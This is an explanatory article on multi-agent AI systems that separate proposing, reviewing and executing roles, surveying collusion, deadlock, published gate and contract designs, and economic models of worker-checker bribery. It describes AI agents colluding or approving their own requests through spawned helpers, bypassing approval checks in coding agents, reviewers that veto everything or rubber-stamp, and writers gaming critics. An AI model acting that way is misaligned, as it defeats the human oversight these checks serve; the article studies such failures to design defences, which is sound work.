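# Multi-agent AI systems with separated roles: collusion, deadlock and stability

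## What it means to separate roles among AI agents

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI models that exchange messages while working on a common task. Each model is an agent, which means it can act over several steps using tools such as a file system, a browser or a payment interface, whereas a chatbot only answers. Designers sometimes divide the work so that no single agent can both decide on a consequential action and carry it out. For example, one agent might propose an action, a second review it and a third execute it. Accountants, constitution writers and security engineers separated roles in this way long before AI designers did, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

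### A payment system with three agents

Role separation means dividing work among agents so that a consequential action needs more than one of them. For example, a company might pay its suppliers through three agents. Agent A reads invoices and prepares transfers. Agent B checks each transfer against the purchase records and approves or vetoes it. Agent C holds the credentials for the company's bank account and makes only the transfers B has approved. Some systems add another agent that judges disputes or audits the record afterwards.

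How separate the company's roles are depends on how the company implements the word "only" in C's job. It may be a stated rule, which is just a sentence in C's prompt, the written instructions that a model receives before it starts work. C still holds the bank credentials and could pay anyone at any moment, so the company is relying on C to follow instructions. Alternatively, it may be an enforced rule, which software or access rights make impossible, or at least difficult, to break. For example, the bank's software may reject every transfer that lacks an order from A and an approval from B.

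Rules stated in a prompt can fail badly. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) gave three language models from different families a prompt that required explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had each model rule on 150 cases, five times per case. The models permitted 349 of the 447 dangerous operations on which they gave a readable decision, or 78.1%. One model treated the request to execute as approval and permitted every dangerous operation. Repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, so the prompt did not produce a consistent rule either. This is a preprint by one independent researcher, and the rate would presumably change with the prompt's wording and the choice of model, but the results still make it hard to treat an instruction as a barrier.

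An agent's authority is the set of actions it can bring about, alone or together with others, regardless of its job title. Under the stated rule, C alone has the authority to pay, but under the enforced rule, only A, B and C together have it.

Authority can also be indirect. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a founding paper of computer security, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) asked how one would establish whether a user named O'Hara could read a certain file. One must check O'Hara's permissions, then whether he may change them, then whether he may change who may change them, and so on. Similarly, if agent A can edit the list of reviewers whose approvals the bank's software accepts, A can appoint itself and bypass B's veto.

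### Why a second agent may add no check

Suppose the company worries about mistakes and adds agent D, with its own bank credentials and no approval requirement. D can now make payments alone, which creates another way for money to leave the account but adds no check on the other agents. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) call this authority replication and distinguish it from separation, where the action can't happen without the added agent.

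Suppose, for illustration, that an agent shown a fraudulent invoice pays it 5% of the time. If two agents both see the invoice and either can pay it alone, the chance that it gets paid is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. If the payment needs both agents, the chance is 0.05², or 0.25%. The second figure holds only if the two agents err independently, which is a large assumption for two AI models.

Any reviewing arrangement also needs a default action for when the agents reach no decision in time. If B has not answered by the deadline, the transfer can lapse or go through. Saltzer and Schroeder favoured refusal as the default, because a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in one that looks for reasons to refuse tends to let something through, which can go unnoticed for a long time. Their argument seems right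 for most transfers, but refusal by default also lets B block a payment merely by staying silent. For wages or an urgent medical order, letting the transfer lapse may be more harmful than letting it go through.

### Collusion, and errors that look like it

Collusion means that agents that should check one another act together against the rule or goal their designer gave them. For example, A prepares a transfer to an account that does not belong to the supplier, and B finds the mismatch but approves the transfer anyway. C looks for B's approval, finds it, and sends the money to the wrong account, all without any agent breaking the enforced rule.

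Agents can also collude by adapting to each other, without agreeing on anything. If the company scores both A and B on the number of transfers completed, A may settle on descriptions that B tends to pass, and B may settle on asking fewer questions. Because neither proposes a deal to the other, the log contains no incriminating message.

Shared error produces the same bad payment without coordination. If A and B run on the same model, a cleverly formatted invoice may mislead both. In the arithmetic above, two reviewers that always make the same mistakes let through 5% of the fraudulent invoices, the same share as one reviewer would.

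The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Changing how the company scores its agents does nothing about an invoice that both of them misread, and swapping B for a different model may do little if the scoring still rewards leniency. One rough test is to replace B with a fresh copy of the same model that has never worked with A. The swap should remove a habit that A and B built up together but leave a shared error in place. The test is imperfect because two copies of one model reason alike, and so could arrive at the same collusive behaviour independently.

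### Blocked decisions

The opposite problem is that no payments go through. B may veto every transfer, perhaps because the company penalises it for approving a bad one but never for refusing a good one. B and C may also wait for each other, if B will not approve a transfer until C confirms that the account holds enough money, and C will not open the account until B has approved.

That mutual wait is a deadlock in the classical sense. Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971), in *System Deadlocks*, who were writing about programs competing for disks and files, identified four conditions that hold whenever one occurs:

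- each task claims exclusive control of what it needs (only B can issue an approval, only C can read the balance);
- each holds on to what it has while it waits for more;
- nobody can take these things away by force;
- the waits form a circle.

They gave the example of cars on the four sides of a square, each blocking the corner that the next one needs. A reviewer that refuses everything fits the four conditions poorly, since B is not waiting for anything. In multi-agent work it makes sense to use "deadlock" more broadly, for any state in which no agent can proceed because each is waiting for or blocking another.

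Livelock looks much healthier than deadlock from outside because both agents keep replying. B returns the transfer with a question about the invoice date. A answers and resubmits. B then asks about the currency, A answers, and B goes back to the date. The transfer gets no closer to a decision, but a monitor that detects deadlock by looking for idle agents will miss the problem.

Computer scientists call a requirement that something never happens a safety property, and a requirement that something eventually happens a liveness property. For example, "no transfer leaves the account without B's approval" is a safety property, while "every valid invoice eventually gets paid" is a liveness property. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines both formally. When a run of a program violates a safety property, the violation occurs at an identifiable point, and no continuation can repair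 it. A property is a liveness property if every finite run can still continue into one that satisfies it, just as an invoice that has waited for a year could in principle be paid tomorrow.

So a system in which B vetoes everything satisfies the safety property, and it will get a perfect score on any evaluation that counts only bad payments. The definition also implies that no finite log can prove a liveness failure. Adding a deadline makes the failure detectable. "Every invoice gets a decision within two days" is a safety property because any violation occurs at a definite moment, and the default action determines what happens then. Alpern and Schneider also classify freedom from deadlock as a safety property, because a deadlock is a discrete bad event, even though the guarantee of service that it violates is a liveness property. They also prove that every property is the intersection of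 a safety property and a liveness property, though one of the two may be trivial.

### When the review becomes a formality

Suppose the payment system has been running for eight months. B has approved many thousands of transfers, almost all of them fine, and now works from A's summary and rarely opens the purchase records. This may be because B's stored notes are full of cases in which A was right, because a manager shortened B's instructions after suppliers complained about delays, or because a manager moved B to a cheaper model.

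Every transfer still carries B's approval, so the system still satisfies the enforced rule and the safety property as written, but the approval no longer works as a check. The system has lost its stability. A system is stable when its division of roles, and the checks that division provides, persist under repeated interaction, pressure and changes in membership.

This failure is hard to detect, because B's approval rate would be near 100% whether it had stopped reading the invoices or was checking them carefully and A's work was excellent. The company could find out which by adding known bad invoices to the queue. The failure is also hard to distinguish from collusion. A reviewer that has merely stopped reading is not colluding, but if A adapts to the inattention and starts to exploit it, the case begins to look like collusion by mutual adaptation.

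### Where the principle comes from

James Madison set out the political version in newspaper essays defending the draft constitution of the United States against critics who complained that it mixed the legislative, executive and judicial branches. In *The Federalist 47*, Madison (1788) agreed that putting all three powers in the same hands was "the very definition of tyranny", but he argued that separation only forbids one body to hold the whole power of two departments. One department may still have partial control over another's acts. His example was the British king, who could not make a law alone but could veto every law. On this reading, B can veto A's transfers without breaching separation, but letting B prepare the transfers it reviews would be a breach.

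Madison also thought that written boundaries were not enough. In *The Federalist 48* (1788) he called them "parchment barriers", which are similar to stated rules. He drew on Thomas Jefferson's account of Virginia, whose constitution declared the branches separate but left judges and executive officers dependent on the legislature for their livelihood. Jefferson added that dividing power among many people within one body did not help: "173 despots would surely be as oppressive as one." Authority replication is slightly different, since legislators have to vote together, but the warning against judging separation by the number of members or agents still applies.

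*The Federalist 51* (1788), probably written by Madison, proposed a remedy. Each department should have the constitutional means to resist the others and a personal motive to do so, and its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others. Madison doubted that an absolute veto would be enough on its own, because its holder might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. An AI reviewer can fail in the same two ways, by approving everything or by blocking what it should not. The means of resistance carry over to AI agents fairly directly, as access rights, but it is much less certain that the motives do. Madison could count on officials wanting to protect their own office, whereas B has no such motive unless its training or its designers supply it.

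In computing, Saltzer and Schroeder listed separation of privilege among eight design principles and credited the observation to Roger Needham in 1973. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people, programs or organisations can hold the keys, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. They gave the examples of bank safe-deposit boxes and the two commands needed to fire a nuclear weapon. This protection depends on the holders being distinct. If two copies of the same model hold the keys, a single deceptive invoice that fools both is enough to defeat it. Saltzer and Schroeder also cautioned that every mechanism shared by several users is a potential path for information between them, and a common workspace for A and B is such a mechanism.

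David Clark and David Wilson's 1987 paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, brought the commercial tradition into computer security. Their principle of separation of duty requires that a sensitive task involve several participants, so that nobody controls it alone. Chen and colleagues recount later work showing that fixed permissions may not capture this principle and that the history of a task can matter too. For example, an agent could safely prepare transfers on Monday and review transfers on Tuesday, as long as it never reviewed its own. The Three Departments of imperial China divided work in almost the same way as the payment system, with one drafting, one reviewing and one executing, and Jing named a design for AI agents after them.

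### The kinds of evidence

Some researchers build a system with separated roles, attack it and count the attacks that succeed. This is the most direct way to learn whether an enforced rule holds against those attacks, but it doesn't show whether the rule holds against others. Jing's benchmark, for instance, excludes collusion among agents.

Theoretical results, mostly from economics and the study of voting and distributed computing, show what must follow from stated assumptions, such as when a bribe between a worker and a checker is profitable, or how many vetoes a group can have before it can no longer make decisions. A proof cannot establish whether language models satisfy those assumptions.

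Human institutions provide the only record of separated roles that covers decades and centuries with real money and power at stake. But countries did not receive their constitutions at random, which makes the effects of those constitutions hard to isolate, and people differ from agents in relevant ways. According to an industry analysis that Jing quotes, a person cannot approve their own request, but agents can do so by routing the request through one another.

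Controlled experiments can show causes, because the researcher changes one thing, such as the reviewer's incentives, and keeps the rest fixed. But the tasks are usually short, the stakes aren't real, and results on one generation of models may not carry over to the next. Long simulations let groups of agents run for many rounds, which makes them well suited to studying whether review gets worse over time. However, they tend to involve few runs and many variables, so it is often hard to tell what caused a result.

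Incident reports can show that a failure happens outside a planned experiment. Examples include the reports on the July 2026 attack on the model-hosting site Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. Such reports can't be used to calculate how often a failure happens, because nobody writes them about runs in which nothing went wrong.

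## Systems designed with separated roles, and what was measured

In most published designs, as in the payment company, one agent proposes an action, another checks it, and an agent or program executes it. The designs differ mainly in what enforces the check, which can be a critic's prompt, access rights, fixed rules or public contracts.

### A planner, an executor and critics with a veto

In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues describe a system of more than 50 agents that their company, Isotopes AI, runs for financial analysis. In one example, a user wants to match nine invoices from three vendors against a company's expense records.

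A planner agent splits the job into eight steps and writes down in advance what an acceptable result looks like. The software won't start until the user approves the plan. A writer agent then writes code to extract the data, the code runs in a separate environment, and a critic compares the result with the criteria. A veto sends work back to the team that produced it without reopening the plan. If the team keeps failing, or two critics object for contradictory reasons, the question goes to a human. In this run, the critic vetoed a result because one vendor's invoices had come through without invoice numbers, and the extraction took four attempts to pass. The system matched eight invoices and correctly reported that the ninth was still awaiting payment.

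Ordinary code enforces the order of the steps, the need for the user's approval and the rule that a writer can't pass its own work. The rivalry between agents comes from the prompt that gives each agent its role, so it is closer to a stated rule than an enforced one. The company also runs writers and critics on models from different providers, which should reduce shared error, but the paper has no comparison with a single-provider version.

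The main data come from 522 sessions with real customers. The critics found nothing to correct in 130 of them and intervened in the other 392. Users eventually accepted the result in 351 of those 392 and rejected it in 41. The headline success rate of 92.1% counts the 130 sessions where the critics found nothing to correct as successes. It also measures whether users accepted the output, not whether the output was right.

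Wrongful vetoes are a bigger problem for interpreting these numbers, because nobody checked whether the rejected drafts were wrong. A veto of good work therefore counts as an error caught. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues acknowledge this gap but suggest that the loop corrects itself, because later attempts "converge toward approval". That doesn't seem safe to assume, since a writer can also respond to a mistaken veto by making good work worse. Similarly, when they asked a single model to verify its own correct answer, it switched to a wrong one in three of five trials.

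The single-agent baseline on the invoice task had only 10 trials. The single agent found the right discrepancy in 6 of them, while the full system succeeded in 18 of 20. This suggests that the full system is more accurate, but chance could explain the gap (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p ≈ 0.14). The full system took 4.2 minutes on average, compared with one to two minutes for the single agent.

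There was no test for collusion, and the evidence on deadlock is indirect. In 109 sessions the agents needed at least six extra rounds, and these sessions accounted for 68% of everything spent on rework. Some presumably involved hard tasks and others may have been close to livelock, but the published figures don't separate the two. The system relies on escalation to a human to end such loops, rather than on a proof that deadlock can't occur.

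### A critic that cannot see the sources

A reviewer that shares all of a worker's information may also share its blind spots. Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, tried to prevent this in a document-writing system by giving two reviewers different access to the sources. A Composer drafts from source material. A Corroborator checks the draft against the sources and marks it substantiated or fabricated. A substantiated draft goes to a Critic, which scores it from 0 to 100, and the draft needs 85 to pass. The Critic cannot see the sources, because a reviewer that knows the evidence exists may overlook a draft's failure to present it.

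Software enforces this restriction by giving the Critic no function for retrieving source documents, so no instruction can make it consult them. Some information about the sources may still reach the Critic, because it can retrieve feedback documents, including the Corroborator's reports on how the draft compares with the sources.

In one case the Composer had to write a literature review from search results that contained only titles, author names and snippets. It invented themes in its first draft, which the Corroborator rejected. On its second attempt, the Composer asked for clarification and delivered nothing to review. Its third attempt was an honest bibliography, which the Critic scored at 28 because it wasn't the requested review. On the fourth, the Composer openly refused to invent a synthesis and offered four alternatives. That version scored 85, and a similar fifth version scored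 92.

Waites argues that the structure made honesty the highest-scoring option. This is plausible, but the system was also drafting the paper about itself and had access to theory about institutional design, so it may have picked up the idea of principled refusal from that theory. Waites acknowledges this confound and mentions an earlier case in which a similar refusal appeared without the theory.

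The overall figures cover 474 tasks, of which the system completed 327. The Corroborator judged 381 of 733 documents, or 52%, to be fabricated, meaning that at least one claim lacked support. A reviewer that flipped a coin would produce about the same split, so the figure doesn't show that the Corroborator can tell good drafts from bad, although Waites takes it as a sign that it can. Showing this would require people to check a sample of its verdicts.

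The Critic's scores rose by an average of 24.9 points between first and last drafts in 98 projects. Some rise is almost guaranteed, because the loop continues until the score reaches 85. The Composer also reads the Critic's comments before each revision, so it may be learning to please the Critic as well as to write better, which would be a mild, one-sided form of collusion by adaptation. The study has no single-agent baseline and no version in which the Critic can read the sources, so the effect of withholding them can't be determined. All the agents ran on models from the Claude 4.5 family, so they may share errors.

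Waites didn't test deadlock either. The system failed on 86 tasks, and users or the system aborted another 60. The aborted tasks cost about twice as much on average as the completed ones, and some had gone through many iterations first. Waites doesn't report how many were aborted because the reviewers could not be satisfied.

### A gate that is not a language model

In both systems the reviewer is a language model, which a worker might persuade. Jing replaces the reviewer with fixed rules. The design has a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor, and it governs agents that can run commands on a computer.

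To delete a file, for example, an agent submits either the command itself or a form that names the operation and the exact file. The gate applies a policy file of 17 rules and returns "allow", "deny" or "ask". "Ask" refers the request to a human, and the default is refusal if the human doesn't respond in time. Each approval can be used only once and carries a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact content that will run. The executor recomputes the hash before acting. The auditor later reads a log of every decision.

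Jing added both properties of the ticket after tests showed they were missing. An early version approved the description of an action but did not lock its content. In two of seven end-to-end tests, a file that had been changed after approval ran and deleted a decoy. A later version let agents reuse old approvals.

To measure the whole design, Jing wrote a benchmark of 313 cases and ran it on eight versions of the system. The security figures rest mainly on 117 dangerous commands, disguised to get past a filter:

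| Version | Disguised attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| No gate | 98.3% |
| Gate that checks command text | 43.6% |
| Full set of roles and checks | 30.8% |
| Full set plus operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

A sandbox restricts what a program can access on the computer, regardless of who approved it. It stopped three quarters of the attacks that had got past the separated roles, so role separation alone does not account for the 7.7%.

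However, the final version refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1%. The gate itself refused none of them, but the sandbox blocked work in folders that the gate had allowed. For comparison, the three language models that Jing tested with only a prompt blocked at most 1 of 30 legitimate tasks but let through between 89.8% and 100% of 59 disguised attacks. These results came from a smaller sample of cases, so the comparison is a better guide to the direction of the difference than to its exact size.

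The 7.7% also comes from a simulation of how the sandbox behaves. When Jing ran the relevant attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that could be evaluated took effect, or 7.6%. The two rates are close, but none of the five attacks that the simulation predicted would succeed was among the five that did.

The timeout prevents an unanswered request from waiting forever, but the benchmark excluded collusion and measured blocked work only as refusals of legitimate tasks. That measurement matters because a bug can look like stricter security in the overall results, as one did when it made the gate refuse two kinds of request every time. The auditor silently lost 31% of its records when eight processes wrote to the log at once, until Jing changed how the processes took turns.

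### Rules written into smart contracts

A company that owns all the agents can install a gate, but when agents belong to different owners, nobody has the authority to install one for everybody. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes using smart contracts to solve this problem. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain. The program carries out its terms automatically, for example by releasing a payment once certain conditions hold, and no single participant can secretly change it.

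AgentCity separates rule-making by agents, execution by software and adjudication by humans. Suppose several agents want to divide up a large job:

1. At least five agents sponsor a proposal. The agents debate it and rank the options, and a vote counts only if 60% take part.
2. Software checks the winning proposal against rules that humans wrote. A clerk agent then fills in a contract template, and software confirms that the contract matches what the agents approved.
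3. Agents bid for the tasks. The contract weighs their reputation, skills and price.
4. The winner does its task and must submit a fingerprint of its activity log before anyone evaluates the work, so that it can't rewrite the log afterwards.
5. Software looks for unusual behaviour and checks the output. If something looks wrong, it freezes the task and refers it to a human panel, which can penalise the agent's owner.

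Humans control how quickly old performance fades from an agent's reputation, how much price and quality count in bidding, the minimum deposits, the voting quorums and the thresholds for a freeze. They also write the procedures that all three branches follow. Agents decide what work gets done and set the budgets, deadlines and quality standards of particular jobs, but they can't change the rules used to judge them.

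The contracts would enforce who may perform which action, but they can't enforce sincere debate or guarantee that a piece of software works internally as its owner claims. The design also assumes that its four clerk agents are trustworthy, which is a substantial assumption because one writes the evidence briefing that agents read before a vote and another turns the result into a contract.

As of April 2026, Ruan and Zhang had results only from a five-agent pilot with mock contracts. They planned 40 runs with 200 agents each, comparing no governance, rules in prompts, rules in contracts and the complete system. (Other groups have since compared enforced rules with stated rules in experiments.) Halfway through each run, they would add five agents instructed to vote identically, to test whether software that looks for suspiciously similar rankings detects them. Ruan and Zhang concede that identical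 votes are the easiest kind of collusion to detect, and that smaller groups, or groups that coordinate only on important votes, may escape detection. They don't propose a direct test of deadlock, but they planned to record how often governance holds up work. A failed proposal can return only once, and a failed task gets at most three rounds of revision, which should limit looping.

Ruan's earlier working paper, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), describes a larger version of the same idea. A "logic monopoly" means that the same agent plans, executes and evaluates its own work. In Ruan's design, independent verification checks the output, and disputes go to a "Judicial DAO". A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, makes decisions through smart contracts. Ruan illustrates the design by tracing a securities settlement across several countries. This example is worked through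 only on paper, so it can show that the parts fit together but not that they would withstand agents trying to collude.

### Measuring who can do what

These designs describe separation in terms of job titles and procedures, which can be misleading if an agent can get the same thing done another way. Chen and colleagues developed AuthorityLens, a method that starts instead from outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the agent's workspace. For each outcome, it checks which groups of participants, human or AI, could bring it about.

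The important groups are the minimal ones, which need every member to produce the outcome. In the payment company, the only minimal group for making a payment is A, B and C together. If the company adds D, which can make a payment alone, D by itself is a second minimal group.

Chen and colleagues calculate three numbers from these groups:

- **System authority** is the share of listed outcomes that the system can bring about at all.
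- **Authority separation** is the size of the smallest group that can bring about an outcome, averaged over the achievable outcomes.
- **Principal authority** measures one participant. For each outcome, the participant scores 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal group that includes it, or 0 if there is none. The average over all listed outcomes is its authority.

For the outcome "make a payment", adding D reduces authority separation from 3 to 1. A's score stays at 1/3, while D scores 1. The method uses this pattern to identify authority replication, in which a new agent gains authority without reducing anyone else's. Adding a reviewer whose approval is necessary would instead lower the original agent's score.

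Chen and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and a third coding agent, OpenCode. They listed 599 outcomes and examined 13 configurations by reading source code and running experiments. The main results were:

| Product and mode | Achievable outcomes | Authority separation | Main agent's authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex, user or AI reviewer approves | 597 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
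| Codex, full access | 599 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, build or plan mode | 537 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 1.857 | 0.527 |
| Gemini CLI, default with AI reviewer | 552 | 2.837 | 0.338 |
| Gemini CLI, few confirmations ("Yolo") | 552 | 1.013 | 0.916 |
| Gemini CLI, "Yolo" with AI reviewer | 552 | 1.993 | 0.468 |

Codex's "full access" mode adds only two outcomes to those the agent can achieve, but it removes the need for anyone's approval for 279 outcomes that previously required a second participant. OpenCode's plan mode restricts ordinary file editing but leaves every outcome as achievable as in build mode, because the agent can reach the same results through other tools or through agents it delegates to. Gemini CLI's plan mode removes the command line, which cuts the achievable outcomes from 552 to 76.

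Extra agents often duplicated existing authority. Each assistant that Codex spawns has the same authority as the main one. In OpenCode, a helper meant only for exploring code could achieve all 537 outcomes alone. Even the AI reviewer in Codex could bring about 134 of the outcomes without the agent it was supposed to review.

Chen and colleagues also found ways around some approval checks in Codex and OpenCode, and reported them privately to the developers. An agent that evaded a check could act alone if there was no sandbox, but still needed a second participant if a sandbox limited what it could reach. This fits Jing's finding that the sandbox provided much of the protection.

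These scores measure what is possible, not how often it happens or how much harm it would do, so deleting an unimportant file can count as much as leaking a password. If the researchers missed a route to some outcome, the true separation may be lower than the table shows. The method also counts a careless reviewer as a full participant, and Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's observation that people approve most permission requests.

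### Agents that approve their own requests

In an August 2026 analysis that Jing quotes, the company Kovrr warned that agents can approve their own requests by routing them through each other.

Suppose the payment company lets agent A create helpers and give them any role, including reviewer. A creates a helper, writes its instructions, chooses which records it sees and asks it to approve a transfer. The bank's software receives an order from A and an approval from a different agent, so it pays. Both messages are genuine, but A controlled the whole decision. Two existing agents could get much the same result by approving each other's requests without checking them.

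AuthorityLens would count agent A and its helper as two participants, so a high separation score doesn't rule out A getting approval through a helper it created. Whether that can happen depends on which permissions helpers inherit. In Codex, spawned assistants get the main agent's permissions but not the reviewer's, so the main agent can't get an approval by creating more of them.

One remedy is to put the policy where agents can't edit it. In Jing's system, the gate, its rules and the log are all outside the agent's reach, and fingerprints of the gate and the rules reveal any later change. In AgentCity, only humans can change the basic contracts. This would stop A from appointing its own reviewer if the policy fixes who may review. It helps less if A can persuade a human to widen A's access, a risk that Jing names but did not measure.

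Another remedy is to take evidence from a component other than the agent under review. If B relies on A's summary of an invoice, A largely controls B's decision. In Jing's design, the executor computes the fingerprint of what will run, so the agent can't substitute something else after approval. Ruan proposes that tasks run inside trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can produce signed evidence of what ran there. AgentCity's fingerprinted log offers less protection because the working agent submits it. The fingerprint prevents the agent from changing the log later, but the agent can still submit a false one.

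AgentCity also traces every agent to a human owner and bars people from judging cases that involve their own agents. Checking ownership could also help with approvals, if software required them to come from agents with different owners. AgentCity doesn't apply this check to rule-making, where each agent has one vote, so an owner with many agents would get many votes but would have to pay a deposit for each agent.

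There is little evidence that these remedies stop self-approval. Jing's headline results assume that the agent itself approves every request the gate refers to a human, so the 7.7% already allows for self-approval of those requests. But the benchmark had no second agent that could help the first get around an outright refusal.

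## Economic theory of collusion between a worker and its checker

Economists have studied the payment company's problem since the 1980s, with a foreman or an auditor in place of agent B. They model when a worker and its checker can both gain by deceiving their employer, and how the employer can make this unprofitable. The results apply to AI agents only if the agents respond to rewards and penalties roughly as the workers and checkers in the models do.

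### Tirole's three-level model

The standard model comes from Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, journal article 1986). In it, a principal owns the business, a worker does the productive work, and a supervisor only gathers information. The payment company corresponds to the principal, A to the worker and B to the supervisor.

The worker knows how hard it worked, and the supervisor sees some evidence of that effort. The principal sees only the outcome and the supervisor's report. In Tirole's example, a factory worker makes pieces, an engineer samples them and counts the faulty ones, and the employer can observe only that a delivery arrived.

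If the employer can see every payment between the engineer and the worker, it can solve the problem by paying the engineer a fixed wage, which gives the engineer no reason to lie, and docking the worker's pay for faulty pieces. The fixed wage fails if the two can pay each other secretly. A report of faults costs the worker money, while leaving them out costs the engineer nothing, so the worker can keep the engineer quiet with a small bribe.

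In Tirole's extreme version, the two agree in advance to share whatever they receive. The employer then can't get useful information at any price and has no reason to hire an engineer. Tirole notes that this result is a special case, since an employer that later observes something related to the true quality, such as customer complaints, can tie the engineer's pay to it.

Most of the side payments Tirole considers are favours, because money leaves evidence. A foreman who covers for his workers gets a calmer workshop, and a defence contractor may hire the official who oversaw its contract. AI agents could similarly approve each other's requests or write favourable notes about each other.

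### The price of silence

Suppose A gains 100 if a bad transfer goes through. For an AI agent, the gain might be a higher score for completed transfers. Suppose also that 30% of any side payment is lost, because favours are an inefficient way to transfer value. A can give up at most 100, of which B receives 70, so B's bonus for reporting rather than staying silent must be at least 70. If the bonus were only 50, A could give up anything between about 72 and 100 and both would be better off. In general, if A gains G and a share k of any side payment is lost, the bonus must be at least (1 − k)G.

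The company can pay B a smaller bonus if B risks a fine for staying silent. If the company discovers one silence in ten and fines B 200 each time it does, silence costs B an average of 20, so a bonus of 50 is enough.

The fixed 30% loss is a simplification. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) derives such losses from the supervisor's dislike of risk in Tirole's model, and finds that they vary with the stakes, the economic environment and the colluding parties' attitudes to risk. Two AI agents that exchange approvals might lose almost nothing, and the bonus would then have to be close to 100.

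The calculation also assumes that B can hide evidence but can't invent it. If B can invent it, a bonus of 70 gives B a reason to reject good transfers and lets it extract favours from A by threatening to reject them. The company can protect itself when B reports a mismatch with the purchase records, because anyone can look them up. Protection is much harder when B reports only that an invoice looks suspicious.

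B could also accept a favour for not looking in the first place. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) added this possibility to Tirole's model in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*. They found that the principal can ignore it if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost, presumably because a supervisor that stops looking would give up a lot of bonuses.

Tirole's theory also predicts that organisations will rely on impersonal rules, because a supervisor with no discretion has no favourable decisions to sell. Jing's policy gate, which applies fixed rules to each command, is an AI version of this. However, fixed rules make no use of what the supervisor knows about the case. *Preventing Collusion Through Discretion* (1996) argues, by contrast, that giving middle managers more discretion can prevent collusion with their workers, provided that the colluders have unequal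 information and that collusion reduces the organisation's total surplus.

### Favours that repeat

Two agents that review each other's work can collude without a side payment, because each can approve the other's bad requests and expect the same in return. Suppose each agent submits one bad request per round. An approval is worth b to the agent that receives it, and the agent that grants it expects a penalty of c from an audit.

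If both approve, each gains b − c. An agent that refuses while its partner approves gains b, because it avoids the expected penalty. But suppose the partner then stops approving its requests forever. Whether refusing pays depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of a gain in the next round relative to the same gain now. Approving in every round is worth (b − c)/(1 − δ), while refusing is worth b once and nothing afterwards. The exchange therefore survives if

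(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, which simplifies to δ ≥ c/b.

With b = 10, an audit rate of 10% and a fine of 40, c is 4 and the threshold is 0.4. Raising the audit rate to 25% makes c equal to b, so the agents gain nothing from the exchange. At 30%, c is 12, so each agent loses 2 per round and the exchange is never worthwhile, however patient they are.

Rotating partners makes the future of any one relationship less valuable. If the company permanently splits up half of the pairs after each round, each agent halves the weight it gives to future favours from its partner, which doubles the threshold to 0.8. If it splits up 60% or more, no exchange of favours can last, even at the 10% audit rate.

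Shuffling agents within a fixed pool is less effective, because old partners meet again. Suppose each agent draws one of n partners at random every round, and refuses only those who have refused it. The threshold becomes nc/(b − c + nc), which is about 0.87 for ten partners and stays below 1 for any n as long as c is below b.

| Arrangement | Audit rate | Discount factor needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
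| Fixed partners | 10% | 0.40 |
| Fixed partners | 20% | 0.80 |
| Fixed partners | 30% | Exchange never pays |
| Half of pairs permanently split each round | 10% | 0.80 |
| Random partner from a pool of ten | 10% | 0.87 |

Rotation has these effects only if an agent's new partners don't know how it treated earlier ones. If agents can read a shared log of who approved what, they can all refuse favours to any agent that once refused one, and the threshold falls back to 0.4. Agents may also keep colluding after they rotate, as colluding agents did in experiments that changed their partners.

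Human organisations rotate supervisors. Tirole gives the examples of French civil servants who move between agencies and outside consultants who work only briefly with each firm. He also describes the counterargument that long relationships give supervisors better information. Rotation can therefore make a checker more independent but less knowledgeable.

The threshold shows when an exchange of favours can sustain itself, but not whether it will start, because mutual refusal is also stable at any discount factor. The calculation also assumes that the agents don't know which round is the last. If both know it is round 50, neither has a reason to approve in that round. Approving in round 49 therefore can't win a favour in round 50, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Tirole cites models in which cooperation survives a known last round because each side is unsure what kind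 of partner it faces.

This theory may still apply to language models, even though a model that forgets everything between tasks has no future favours to protect. Designers often give agents stored notes, which provide a record of past interactions. Training over many rounds could also select for agents that return favours, even if the agents never calculate c/b.

### Dividing the checking between two bodies

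Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort's *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999) argues that two checkers with partial information can be harder to corrupt than one with all of it. In the model, regulators can partly discover a firm's private information. A single regulator that learns everything there is to discover knows exactly what its silence is worth to the firm, but a regulator that learns only one part doesn't, because the value of its silence depends on what the other regulator found. This uncertainty weakens its bargaining position with the firm.

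A simplified example shows how the employer can benefit. Suppose B1 checks purchase records and B2 checks delivery records. Each independently has a 50% chance of finding evidence against a bad transfer, and a report from either stops the transfer. A single checker with both sets of records would find evidence 75% of the time. The company would have to pay it 70 each time it did, or an average of 52.5 per bad transfer.

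With two checkers, the company can pay 70 to a checker that reports alone and only a token amount to each if both report. If only one has evidence, the bonus is enough to keep it honest. If both have evidence, A would have to give each of them 70 for their silence, because either could earn that by reporting alone. A can deliver only 70 in total, so it can't bribe both. The company pays the full bonus only when exactly one checker finds evidence, which happens half the time, so its average cost is about 35.

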